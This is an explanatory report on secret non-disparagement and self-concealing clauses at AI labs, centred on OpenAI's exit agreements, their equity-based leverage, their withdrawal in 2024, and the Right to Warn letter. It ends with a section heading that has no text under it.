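# Secret non-disparagement clauses at AI labs, and agreements that forbid their own disclosure

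## What these agreements forbid, and what it means for one to hide itself

Employees of AI labs, the companies that build advanced AI systems, usually sign contracts that limit what they may say about their work, and some of those limits still apply after they leave. Suppose a safety researcher resigns from a lab and gives no public reason. She may have no complaint, she may have one and prefer to keep it to herself, or she may have promised never to criticise the company and never to mention that promise. Her silence looks the same to outsiders in each case, and if she did make the promise, she cannot tell them so without breaking it.

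OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, used agreements of this kind. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen the company's exit agreement. She wrote that it barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for life, and that even acknowledging the agreement would breach it. Simon Willison reproduces the passage on his weblog. Anthropic, which makes Claude, then acknowledged that it had also used concealed clauses. In autumn 2026 researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain protested against a lifetime ban on criticism in their contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

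### Three promises, often in one document

People tend to call all of these contracts "NDAs", but the promises in them do quite different things. A severance agreement from McLaren Macomb, a hospital in Michigan, combined several such promises. In June 2020 the hospital laid off eleven workers who had greeted patients and visitors at its surgery centre, and offered severance pay to any who signed it. The terms appear in *NLRB v. McLaren Macomb* (2024), a ruling by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, on the dispute that followed.

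Signers promised not to disclose information "of a confidential, privileged, or proprietary nature" that they learned through the job. This is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) in the strict sense, a contract not to reveal specified information, such as trade secrets. At an AI lab, it would stop our researcher from publishing how the lab trained its latest model, but not from calling the lab careless, as long as she revealed no secrets in explaining why. In practice, this can still limit her criticism, since her best evidence of carelessness may be confidential.

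The hospital's workers also promised not to make statements to its employees or the public that "could disparage or harm the image" of the hospital, its parent company or its officers. This is a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise someone. Such a clause can cover true statements, which are generally not defamatory, and opinions about publicly known facts. If a newspaper reported that the lab had released a model without the safety tests it had announced, the researcher would break her promise by calling that reckless, even if she learned of it from the newspaper.

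Finally, the workers agreed to keep the terms of the agreement confidential. They could disclose them only to a spouse, to a professional adviser when they needed legal or tax advice, or to a court or agency that compelled them to. This makes the contract a self-concealing agreement, meaning one whose signer may not reveal its terms or, in some versions, its existence. If a friend asks the researcher whether she is free to criticise her old employer, she can't truthfully answer "no" without disclosing one of the terms.

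An NDA restricts sharing information, while a non-disparagement clause restricts expressing negative opinions, even about public facts. A self-concealment clause keeps other people from learning that any restriction exists. Either of the first two can be used without the third. Engineers at technology companies routinely sign NDAs, and the fact that everyone knows this doesn't make the secrets less safe. A company could be just as open about a ban on criticism, and listeners could then take the ban into account when a former employee said only pleasant things.

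These agreements also differ in how much they require signers to hide. The hospital's clause, as worded, hid only the terms. A former greeter could apparently have said that she had signed a severance agreement whose contents she could not discuss, which would have given others some warning. According to Piper, OpenAI's agreement forbade even that admission.

The fairness of a non-disparagement clause depends partly on whether it binds both sides. The hospital's ban bound only the worker. Under a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the person who has left, which a dismissed researcher looking for her next job might value a good deal.

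### When people sign, and what they get or keep

Some employees sign at hiring, in exchange for the job. The DeepMind staff found their ban in their employment contracts, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* (2026), which relays reporting by The Washington Post. Promises made at this stage are easy to overlook. IBTimes UK, repeating what an employee told the Post, reports that some of the British staff discovered the clause only when a former colleague spoke about hers on the BBC and they checked their own contracts.

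Others sign when the employer lets them go and offers severance, meaning money or benefits beyond their final pay. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, describes these agreements in *Q&A-Understanding Waivers of Discrimination Claims in Employee Severance Agreements*. Senior executives often negotiate severance terms when they join, while other employees typically first see an agreement when they are let go. Like any contract, a severance agreement needs consideration, which means each side must give something of value that the other does not already have a right to. A lump sum counts if it is paid on top of what the worker has already earned, such as holiday pay.

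In return for that sum, the employer usually wants a general release, a document in which the departing employee gives up legal claims against the company. In one case the EEOC describes, a worker laid off from a car assembly plant took $100,000 for signing a release, then sued over harassment and discrimination. The court enforced the release because its text was clear, she had a lawyer and ample time, and the money was fair payment for signing. If a release covers age discrimination claims, US law gives the employee at least 21 days to consider the offer and seven days after signing to revoke it.

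In a release of this sort, the signer gives up the right to sue. The release does not by itself limit what the signer may say, but employers often put a non-disparagement clause in the same document. Someone who has agreed in advance to sign "a general release" may therefore be given a document that also restricts what they can say, and this difference became important at OpenAI.

A person who resigns usually gets no severance, so the company has less to offer for a signature, but equity can give it another source of leverage. Technology companies pay part of their staff's compensation in shares, or in units that work somewhat like shares, which employees earn over time on a schedule in the contract. Equity an employee has already earned is called vested. If a contract grants 400 shares over four years, 100 at the end of each, an employee who leaves after three years has 300 vested shares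 and no claim to the last 100. People generally think of the 300 as theirs, much like salary they have already been paid.

Equity in a private company is hard to sell because no stock exchange lists it. Holders often have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for them to sell some of their equity. A former employee can therefore depend on her old employer both to keep her equity and to sell it. If the company excludes her from the sale, she still has the equity but cannot turn it into cash.

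According to Piper's report, as quoted by Willison, departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign the exit agreement, or who signed and broke it, could lose all their vested equity. The hospital greeter who refused the severance bargain went without extra money, but an OpenAI employee who refused to sign risked losing equity she had already earned, which Piper thought was likely worth millions of dollars.

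### Why companies ask

There are good reasons for most of this confidentiality. A lab that has spent heavily on a training method loses much of its advantage if the engineer who ran it can describe it to a rival. Keeping other information secret, such as customers' private data or an unfixed security hole, protects people outside the company. Many people who dislike non-disparagement clauses don't object to NDAs that cover these matters.

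Severance clauses can also be defended. Employers use releases to reduce the risk of lawsuits, as the EEOC notes. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Talking About The NLRB's New Rulings on Confidentiality, Non-Disparagement, and Severance Offers*, explains that clauses limiting speech are usually meant to protect the employer's reputation from disgruntled former staff and to keep sensitive details, such as the amount paid, private. Someone who has just lost a job may be angry and wrong, and a company that keeps personnel matters private cannot easily answer her in public. The employee gets money without a lawsuit and can turn the offer down.

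The administrative law judge who first heard the hospital's case found its clauses lawful. According to the Sixth Circuit, the judge reasoned that signing was voluntary, that the hospital made the offer only to workers it had already let go, and that the agreement didn't affect benefits they had already accrued. Those seem to me the right factors to consider, whether or not the judge reached the right result. A lifetime ban in an employment contract binds people who still work for the company, and an exit agreement that puts vested equity at risk threatens the kind of benefits that the hospital's agreement left alone.

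In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces US labour law, overruled the judge and held that broad language like the hospital's in a severance offer can be unlawful in itself. Venable's *Will the NLRB Revisit McLaren Macomb?* (2026) reports that a judge still applied that rule in May 2026. However, according to Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb* (2026), the Board's general counsel wants to challenge it.

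Employers have a weaker business case for keeping the agreement itself secret. An employer that pays one worker generously has a fair reason to keep the sum private, since the next worker might open negotiations at that figure. But it could keep the payment confidential and still let signers disclose the ban on criticism. Many employers probably never consider this, because the confidentiality term comes with a lawyer's standard template.

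The law protects certain reports of wrongdoing or danger, called protected disclosures, from contract terms and retaliation. In Britain, section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any term of a worker's agreement to the extent that it would prevent such a disclosure. According to IBTimes UK, the worker must reasonably believe that the information is in the public interest and tends to show a specified kind of failure, such as a crime, a breach of legal duty or a danger to health and safety. Much ordinary criticism would probably not qualify, so a researcher who thinks her lab's strategy is foolish, but cannot point to such a failure, may still be bound by her promise not to say so.

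### Refusing to answer without giving the answer away

Governments have long faced the problem of hiding that a secret exists. When a US agency cites a legal ground for withholding a record, it ordinarily confirms that the record exists (Office of Government Information Services, 2024). In a Glomar response, the agency instead refuses to confirm or deny that the record exists. It gives the same answer whether or not there is a record, so the answer reveals nothing. The name comes from a 1970s lawsuit over the CIA's ties to a ship, the Glomar Explorer.

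Refusing to confirm or deny that records exist works only if an agency does it consistently. In *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986), the US Department of Justice describes a hypothetical agency that answers nine requests for investigative files on named people with "no records" but refuses to confirm or deny on the tenth, so the tenth requester knows there is a file.

Meta-honesty is honesty about when one would lie, mislead or withhold information. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the term in *Meta-Honesty* (2018). He would lie to the Gestapo about Jews hidden in his attic, and thinks he should say so frankly when someone asks in general terms what he would lie about. He insists that a meta-honest person should still lie only where an unusually honest person would.

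People who are free to speak can use a simpler device, the canary statement, which is a public declaration that one is under no secret obligation. *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, records one from Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked on policy at OpenAI and stated that he was "not under any non-disparagement obligations to OpenAI". Someone who had signed a self-concealing agreement could not truthfully say the same, so the absence or removal of such a statement may be informative. It is less informative if many people who are under no secret obligation also never make one.

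The cases that follow bear on a moral question and a question about evidence. If it is wrong for a company to buy a person's silence, what further wrong does it commit by also buying her silence about the agreement? And what can outsiders learn from people who say nothing when some of them may be forbidden to explain why?

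## OpenAI's exit agreements, 2017 to 2024

By 2017, OpenAI was already asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. A former employee from that time replied that the exit agreement had banned criticism and required secrecy about the ban. It had not threatened anyone's equity, because OpenAI was then a non-profit whose staff held none.

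The threat that people who refused to make the promise would lose money dates from 2019, according to a message to staff from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, that was leaked to Vox. Accounts of the affair often don't distinguish between people who left before and after that change. Someone who left in 2018 did not risk losing millions of dollars by refusing, and may have signed simply because the document came with the rest of the paperwork.

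### The condition attached to the equity

Vox reported that OpenAI was worth about $80 billion by 2024 and that equity often made up most of what its employees expected to earn there. Employees held this equity as units in a holding company, Aestas Management Company, LLC.

Under the documents governing those units, anyone who left had 60 days to sign a general release or lose their vested units. This would have seemed a modest request to a new employee who knew what a general release usually means. If she had no plans to sue OpenAI, she could expect to sign without losing anything she cared about.

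She would meet the condition again when she resigned. OpenAI's exit letter (2024) required departing staff to sign "a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep their vested units. The document that followed was titled "General Release" and had 25 numbered paragraphs. One contained the release she would have expected, which covered known and unknown claims over matters from unpaid bonuses to discrimination and defamation, except those that the law does not let people give up.

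Other paragraphs, unrelated to lawsuits, required the employee to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". They also barred her from disparaging OpenAI or interfering with its business relationships, with no end date on either promise.

It is debatable whether the equity documents entitled OpenAI to all of this. The exit letter described the condition as a release of claims, which need not mention criticism. A well-advised employee might have offered to sign a release without the non-disparagement clause, but she would have been risking a large part of her savings on her lawyer's reading of the contract.

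In exchange for these promises, OpenAI offered to let the employee keep the units that had already vested. The employee in the earlier example, who leaves with 300 vested shares, would still have 300 shares after signing, which is what she thought she had before. OpenAI could reply that the units had always depended on her signing a release, so keeping them was worth something. That may be a fair answer about the release, but it doesn't explain what she got for giving up the right to criticise. Piper wrote in Vox that when she read this part of the agreement, she knew OpenAI had crossed a line that many people in tech consider "close to sacred".

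Even after an employee signed, OpenAI was entitled to recover the equity, along with damages and its legal costs, if it could prove a breach. A former employee who published a scathing essay five years later could lose any units she still held and owe damages, which the agreement did not cap. Most disputes would go to a private arbitrator in San Francisco, so a dispute over the agreement might not have brought it into open court.

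### Seven days to sign

The equity documents gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but the release became void if they did not sign it within seven days. Vox found the seven-day deadline in two of the cases it reviewed. Missing it would not by itself have cancelled an employee's units, because the 60 days were still running, but the employee would have had to wait for OpenAI to issue another release.

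A week gave employees little time to find an employment lawyer and review the release. When one employee asked for another week in the spring of 2024, a company representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". When another asked for two more weeks, OpenAI warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and said it was "just doing things by the book". But Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer whom Vox consulted, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

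The release also covered age discrimination claims, so the 21-day minimum applied to any employee aged 40 or over. It included a statement that the employee was signing voluntarily, without duress, and either had a lawyer or had chosen not to have one. An employee who had just met resistance when asking for time to find a lawyer would have had to sign that statement.

Vox reported that most people gave in. One former employee declined to sign the first agreement and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then switched from telling him it could cancel his units to warning him in documents that, unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or other sales the company arranged.

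Exclusion from tender offers was a serious threat. Beth Barnes, who heads research at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, held OpenAI equity after leaving the company. In a reply to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that chances to sell were intermittent and that OpenAI had not let her donate the equity or give it to another employee. Someone excluded from the tender offers might therefore be unable to sell her units or even give them away, though OpenAI could truthfully say that it had never taken them back.

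Vox asked whether the company had used this tactic or planned to. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". This might reassure people who had joined a competitor, but the spokesperson did not address those who had refused to sign. Vox could not establish who had authorised the threat.

The holding company's documents also gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could take part in a tender offer. If OpenAI dismissed an employee, it could reduce her vested holdings to zero, again at its "sole and absolute discretion". As Vox described it, this second power would not have applied to someone who resigned. Former employees were still nervous, because OpenAI could publicly give up one way of punishing them and keep others.

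These powers seem inconsistent with the companies' purpose. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) governs another of the companies that granted units to staff. It opens with a notice that the company's duty to the mission of safe and beneficial AI comes before any duty to make a profit. A source close to OpenAI complained to Vox that documents meant to put this mission first had "set up multiple ways to retaliate" against departing critics.

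### What signers could reveal

The secrecy clause required the employee to keep "the terms and monetary settlement amount of this Agreement completely confidential", but did not mention the agreement's existence. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024) reported that even acknowledging the NDA would breach it, but the clause's wording is a little narrower. Read literally, it let a former employee say that she had signed a general release when she left OpenAI, as long as she did not say what was in it. The Michigan hospital's clause was similar in this respect.

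Piper's sentence is accurate if by "the NDA" she meant the secrecy clause rather than the whole document. The secrecy clause is one of the terms, so a signer who told anyone about it would be disclosing a term. The sentence overstates the clause only if it means signers could not admit to having signed anything.

The release also required signers to protect "proprietary information" that they learned during their employment, and OpenAI listed policies, staffing and "contract provisions" as examples. A cautious signer who received the release before her last day might reasonably have worried that its existence counted as proprietary information.

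I doubt the difference matters much to outsiders. A former employee who says "I signed a general release" sounds like she is describing routine paperwork. Listeners would need to know that the release contained a lifelong ban on criticism to understand her silence, and she could not tell them that on any of these readings.

The employee could show the terms to her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, spouse or partner, parents and children, but she was liable if one of them told anyone else. She could also disclose the terms when the law required it, and could give information to government agencies. The release preserved any rights under US labour law that a contract cannot waive. Those rights might have protected a warning to colleagues, though she would probably have needed a lawyer to find that out. No exception let her tell a reporter, or a friend outside the company who was deciding whether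 to accept a job there.

The former employee from 2017 received an email in 2024 releasing them from the ban on criticism. They wanted to say so publicly, but according to their reply to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, they then realised that they were still bound by a promise not to acknowledge the ban. Even saying "I used to be bound, but now I'm not" seemed to be forbidden, so they said nothing until OpenAI's human resources department gave them permission. They conceded that they might have been unusually cautious or pedantic, but if the earlier agreement resembled the one from 2024, they had read it correctly.

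### What counted as criticism or interference

The ban on criticism covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". Like other non-disparagement clauses, it could cover true criticism, though the requirement about reputational harm narrows it somewhat. For example, it might cover a newspaper column that uses a model's faults to argue that the company is reckless, but not a technical paper that lists the same faults. The ban also protected OpenAI's officers, directors, lawyers and equity holders, among others.

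Barnes signed this agreement but assumed that it did not cover reasonable or factual criticism, because the idea of OpenAI suing her for saying something true seemed absurd. She was pretty sure it had never occurred to her that the company could take back her equity or stop her selling it. She wrote that signing probably had some effect on her, but mainly because she wanted AI labs to see her as someone who keeps her agreements and can be trusted with confidential information. She thought that ordinary confidentiality agreements and the informal ways labs can make life harder for critics and their colleagues did more to discourage criticism.

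Her account suggests that not every former employee kept quiet for fear of losing a fortune. It also suggests that the ban weighed most on people who take their promises seriously, whatever they thought OpenAI would do to enforce it. Outsiders would have most reason to trust these people's opinions of the company.

Jacob Hilton, another former employee who had signed, thought the effect varied a lot. In the discussion under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, he wrote that some people may have felt quite constrained, while others may not have noticed the clause when they signed. He disclosed that he still had a financial interest in the company.

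Hilton disagreed with the post mainly about the promise not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with current or prospective employees, current or previous founders, portfolio companies, suppliers, vendors or investors. According to the post, this banned any action that might damage OpenAI's finances or make the company less valuable. If that were right, a former employee who went to work for the government could break her promise by writing a strict safety rule, even if she never criticized OpenAI.

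Hilton thought this was a wild misreading, and that the promise was only meant to stop people from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. The post's writers replied that "interference" in contracts typically means anything that disrupts, damages or impairs business, and that the long list of relationships seemed to cover nearly everything. They added a note to the post saying that they were not lawyers and were not confident he was wrong.

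The text mostly supports Hilton. A clause meant to forbid all damage to the business would presumably mention customers, but the list doesn't include them. The paragraph on penalties also refers to "non-solicitation obligations set forth in this Agreement". A non-solicitation clause is a promise not to lure away a company's staff or business partners, and the sentence about interference is the only one in the release that looks like one. OpenAI used the same term in 2024, when it told Barnes that it would release her from the "non-solicitation" provision.

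The wording could still cover some ordinary criticism. A former employee who advised an engineer to turn down a job at OpenAI, or told an investor that its safety work was poor, could damage one of the listed relationships. Courts sometimes interpret an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, but the employee had agreed to have the release read by its plain meaning and "not strictly for or against" either side.

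### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, joined the company in 2022 and quit in April 2024, according to Fortune (2024). He wrote that he left because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defines as AI that is generally smarter than humans. He refused to sign the exit agreement OpenAI offered him.

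Kokotajlo believed that refusing to sign would cost him his vested equity, which he estimated at 85% or more of his family's net worth. Wikipedia's *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)* puts it at about $2 million. He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI in the future, though he said at the time that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. The confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined still applied, so refusing could at most leave him free to give his opinions and discuss facts that were not confidential.

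Kokotajlo's refusal to sign also left him free to discuss the agreement, because he had never promised to keep its terms secret. Employees who signed could not tell anyone what OpenAI had asked for, and keeping the freedom to do so meant risking their equity. This helps explain how the arrangement lasted for years at a company with many outspoken employees. By May 2024, Kokotajlo had confirmed that he still had his vested equity, according to Wikipedia.

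Some employees who left OpenAI before Kokotajlo had not signed the agreement, although some people have written that everyone had. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* records several former employees who were free of it. Remco Zwetsloot, who left in 2018, and Chris Painter both reported that they had not signed. Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger were also free of it, either because they had refused to sign or because OpenAI had never asked them to. OpenAI did not offer the agreement to Geoffrey Irving, which Piper took as some evidence that the company had not imposed it uniformly. One person who replied to the post had left before any equity vested, so the threat of losing vested equity would have meant little to them.

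OpenAI told Vox that it had never taken away vested equity "even when people didn't sign the departure documents", which implies that some people hadn't signed. Kokotajlo stands out because he refused to sign even though he believed he would lose a great deal of money, and then talked about it publicly.

### What the executives knew

Piper's first report came out on 17 May 2024, when people were already wondering what was happening inside OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike had just resigned. They had led the team that worked on controlling AI systems more capable than humans. Leike's first public explanation was only "I resigned." Piper argued that former employees were saying so little because of the exit agreement. This was a good explanation for much of the silence, but on the morning her report appeared, Leike said publicly that he was worried about OpenAI moving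 away from a culture focused on safety.

After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper in a statement that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on social media. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back any vested equity, but admitted that its exit documents had contained a provision about "potential equity cancellation". He wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Vox published a second report on 22 May, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Several of the documents carried the names of senior executives.

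| Document | What it provided | Who signed for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation documents of the holding company, 10 April 2023 | Vested equity vanishes unless the employee signs a general release within 60 days; OpenAI may cut a dismissed employee's holdings to zero and decide who can sell in tender offers | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| Exit letter, 2024 | The employee must sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep her vested units | Diane Yoon, vice president of people, and Jason Kwon, as general counsel |
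| General Release, 2024 | The employee gives up her claims and makes the promises about secrecy, criticism and interference, in exchange for keeping her vested units | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

All three signatures on the signature page of the incorporation documents were Altman's. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the leaked documents to suggest that he did know. They make his statement that he did not know harder to believe, but chief executives sign many long documents prepared by their lawyers, and a signature does not prove that he read every clause.

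It also depends on what Altman meant by "this". He may have meant that he didn't know the provision existed. But the incorporation documents addressed the subject in several passages, and the power they gave OpenAI was unusual enough that one would expect a lawyer to point it out to him. Or he may have meant that he didn't know staff were using the provision to pressure departing employees. That is easier to believe, since his name is not on the exit letter or the release. But his apology mentioned only the exit documents, not the similar powers in documents he had signed himself.

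Kwon and Yoon can less plausibly claim ignorance, because the exit letter is short and states in one plain sentence that people must sign a release to keep their vested units. Kwon wrote to staff that the team had caught the problem about a month earlier, and added, "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me." He may have meant that nobody had thought through the condition's effect once the release also banned criticism. But he had signed the letter that announced the condition, so he can hardly have meant that nobody in charge knew about it.

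Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge. The company did not answer directly, but Kwon sent a statement apologising for the distress and promising to fix the problem. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that by 23 May OpenAI was releasing most of its former staff from the ban on criticism.

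## How OpenAI withdrew the clauses, and what remained

OpenAI gave up its exit terms within six days of Piper's first report, after using some of them for at least seven years. Altman's apology of 18 May 2024 was mainly about the threat to cancel equity. On 23 May OpenAI went further and said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from clauses they had already signed, unless the clause was mutual. It wrote to former employees the same day and told current staff about the change, according to Bloomberg.

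### What the emails promised

OpenAI sent former employees differently worded messages, and the differences affected what recipients could safely do next. In the message that Bloomberg reviewed, OpenAI wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the person had signed the agreement. This removed the main threat behind the ban but left the ban in place. The old agreement also made signers liable for damages, which the promise about units did not limit.

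Some emails also dealt with the agreement. In one version, quoted by a commenter under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". On its face, this covers the whole general release, including the secrecy clause. But it states only OpenAI's intention, which could change before a former employee published, for example, a critical book five years later.

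The former employee from 2017 seems to have received different wording. OpenAI wrote that it "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision". This is firmer, because a release is meant to end an obligation rather than leave it in place unenforced. It is also narrower, because it covers only those two promises and not the rest of the agreement.

OpenAI told Barnes it would release her from the same two provisions in the general release and did not intend to enforce them in other documents she had signed. She understood that OpenAI had released some other people from the entire agreement.

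### Whether an email could change the contract

Barnes called her notice informal and thought its legal status was unclear, because the original agreement required any change to be in writing and signed by both parties. Other critics pointed out that OpenAI had received nothing in return for its promise, so the email might lack the consideration a contract needs. They also wondered whether the person who sent it had the authority to give up the company's rights.

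These doubts are reasonable but easy to overstate. OpenAI was giving up its own rights and had said so in writing. Courts can sometimes hold a company to a written assurance that people have relied on, even without a new contract. Barnes also understood from recent legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable in the first place, and she thought that suing someone over reasonable safety criticism would be totally against OpenAI's interests.

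A lawsuit was unlikely, but a cautious former employee might still have hesitated to criticize the company, because the agreement didn't cap damages and even a weak case costs money to defend. OpenAI could have removed this doubt at little expense by signing a one-page release for each person and asking them to countersign it.

### How many people OpenAI released

Few former employees said publicly that OpenAI had released them. Anyone the company had left out might still be forbidden to say so, so a partial release could look much like a complete one from outside. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* said that OpenAI had probably not emailed everyone, and its main concern was people who had gone on to work in AI policy or safety evaluation.

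Piper commented under the post that she was quite confident the release was wide. She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before OpenAI sent the emails, and all of them later told her that it had released them. They were not people she would have expected OpenAI to favor. Many others had since confirmed the same. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she had heard from nobody still under the ban, and she thought anyone who was would probably have contacted her anonymously.

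She also doubted that OpenAI had a motive to cheat. If it had announced a general release and then quietly withheld it from a large group, it would have gained little and had trouble keeping the secret.

This is good evidence about ordinary former staff but weaker evidence about a few prominent people, whose case the post called more concerning. Piper's argument from hearing no complaints also assumes that people would break a promise of secrecy by messaging a reporter. The most scrupulous signers might not have done that, even anonymously.

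Piper found that OpenAI had not reliably emailed people who had signed before 2019. It released them if they wrote to its human resources department, but they had to know that they could ask.

### Freed people who could not say so

The 2017 employee thought they needed permission to announce their release because the email released them from the ban on criticism but not from their separate promise to keep the ban secret. On a strict reading, they could now criticize OpenAI but couldn't explain why they had not done so earlier.

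Another commenter assumed that people whose emails covered "the Agreement" were also free of the secrecy clause. The 2017 employee accepted that the problem might be limited to people who had left by the end of 2019, a group OpenAI had also contacted less reliably.

An employer that wants to end an ordinary ban on criticism can announce it, and its former staff can confirm that it has kept its word. If the ban is also secret, the employer has to lift the secrecy first or in the same message. Otherwise the people it has freed stay quiet, and outsiders may conclude that it never freed them. Former employees can ask for permission to speak, but this only helps one person at a time, and it tells the company that they want to talk about the agreement, which some would rather not reveal. One more sentence in the email, lifting the secrecy as well, would have avoided this problem.

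### The exception for mutual clauses

OpenAI kept the ban on criticism for people it had promised not to criticize in return. There is a fair argument for this, since a former executive might not want to lose her own protection, but OpenAI could have let each of these people choose whether to keep the agreement.

Piper wrote that the exception included Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic. Hilton's "strong guess" was that it covered the people who had left OpenAI to start Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior employees. If they were right, the exception covered few people, but some of them knew a great deal about OpenAI and had gone on to run one of its main competitors.

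A mutual clause still keeps the public from hearing the opinions the former executive and the company have of each other. According to the post, mutual clauses would still be a problem for anyone working in safety evaluation or policy, and it was important to find out who had them.

### Tender offers and confidentiality

The promise not to cancel vested units left open whether their owners could sell them. OpenAI had already threatened to exclude an employee from tender offers for resisting the exit agreement, and its message to former staff in May did not rule this out. Hilton, whom OpenAI had released, wrote that there might still be "additional avenues for retaliation", though he was optimistic that the company would soon deal with them. He thought the risk of retaliation was one reason so few people had announced their release.

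Barnes was in a safer position because she had sold all her units the year before, to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work. Others could not sell until OpenAI arranged another sale, so they had a reason to be tactful until then, even if nobody at OpenAI threatened them.

In August 2024, according to a news item carried by CapEdge, Altman said that OpenAI had removed its non-disparagement clauses for employees and the provisions that let it cancel vested equity. Removing those provisions protects employees better than a promise not to use them. But it did not necessarily remove OpenAI's separate power to decide who could sell their equity.

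The same month, two Democrats in Congress, Warren and Trahan, asked Altman to describe OpenAI's protections for whistleblowers, and cited a "discrepancy" between his public comments and reports of what the company had done. In another letter, which Senator Schatz's office published, senators noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict policies against retaliation and to give whistleblowers a way to report concerns, and asked whether OpenAI did the same.

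Ordinary confidentiality duties also remained, so in May OpenAI mainly gave former employees back the freedom to comment on the news. A former employee who had watched the company skip a safety test still could not describe what happened unless the law protected the disclosure.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, some current and former employees of AI companies called for changes to the companies' confidentiality agreements in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments about them. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, they wrote, but confidentiality agreements allow them to raise their concerns only with "the very companies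 that may be failing to address these issues". They thought whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Companies would not make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
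3. They would let employees raise concerns about risks in public, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first request went beyond what OpenAI had conceded in May. It made no exception for mutual clauses, and its ban on hindering vested benefits would surely cover excluding a critic from a tender offer.

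The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept. The signers agreed that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should use an anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted employees to stay free to go public. A company would reasonably ask who decides whether the process is adequate or has failed. An engineer might sincerely believe she had to publish details of a training method to show that it was dangerous, and a competitor could then copy it. But if the company alone decides, an employee whose concern it has wrongly dismissed has nowhere else to take it.

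Thirteen people signed the letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, had ties to Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Seven gave their names, including Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders and Nanda, who was still at DeepMind. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

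OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", and pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). A hotline partly meets the second request, but the signers wanted a process that would also reach regulators and an independent organisation, and that employees could check was anonymous.

The signers gave few details of what had gone wrong. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in that day's New York Times was about Microsoft. He said that, as some employees saw it, Microsoft had added an updated GPT-4 to Bing before testing it properly, which the company denied. Platformer suggested the agreements the signers were under might explain why their charges seemed thin.

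That may be right, but the exit agreement can't have kept Kokotajlo from saying more, because he never signed it. Either his ordinary duty of confidentiality held him back or he had little more to report, and outsiders could not tell which. The whole letter has the same weakness, because readers had to trust that the signers knew something worth hearing.

Barnes liked a more modest idea, which she credited to Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher. A lab would mark some of its public statements as "underlined", and employees could anonymously attach caveats or contradictions to those statements for everyone to see. Suppose a lab promises to pause development at a certain capability level until it has a particular safeguard. If staff know that nobody is building the safeguard, they could call the promise doubtful without revealing any secrets.

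### Three dismissals in October 2026

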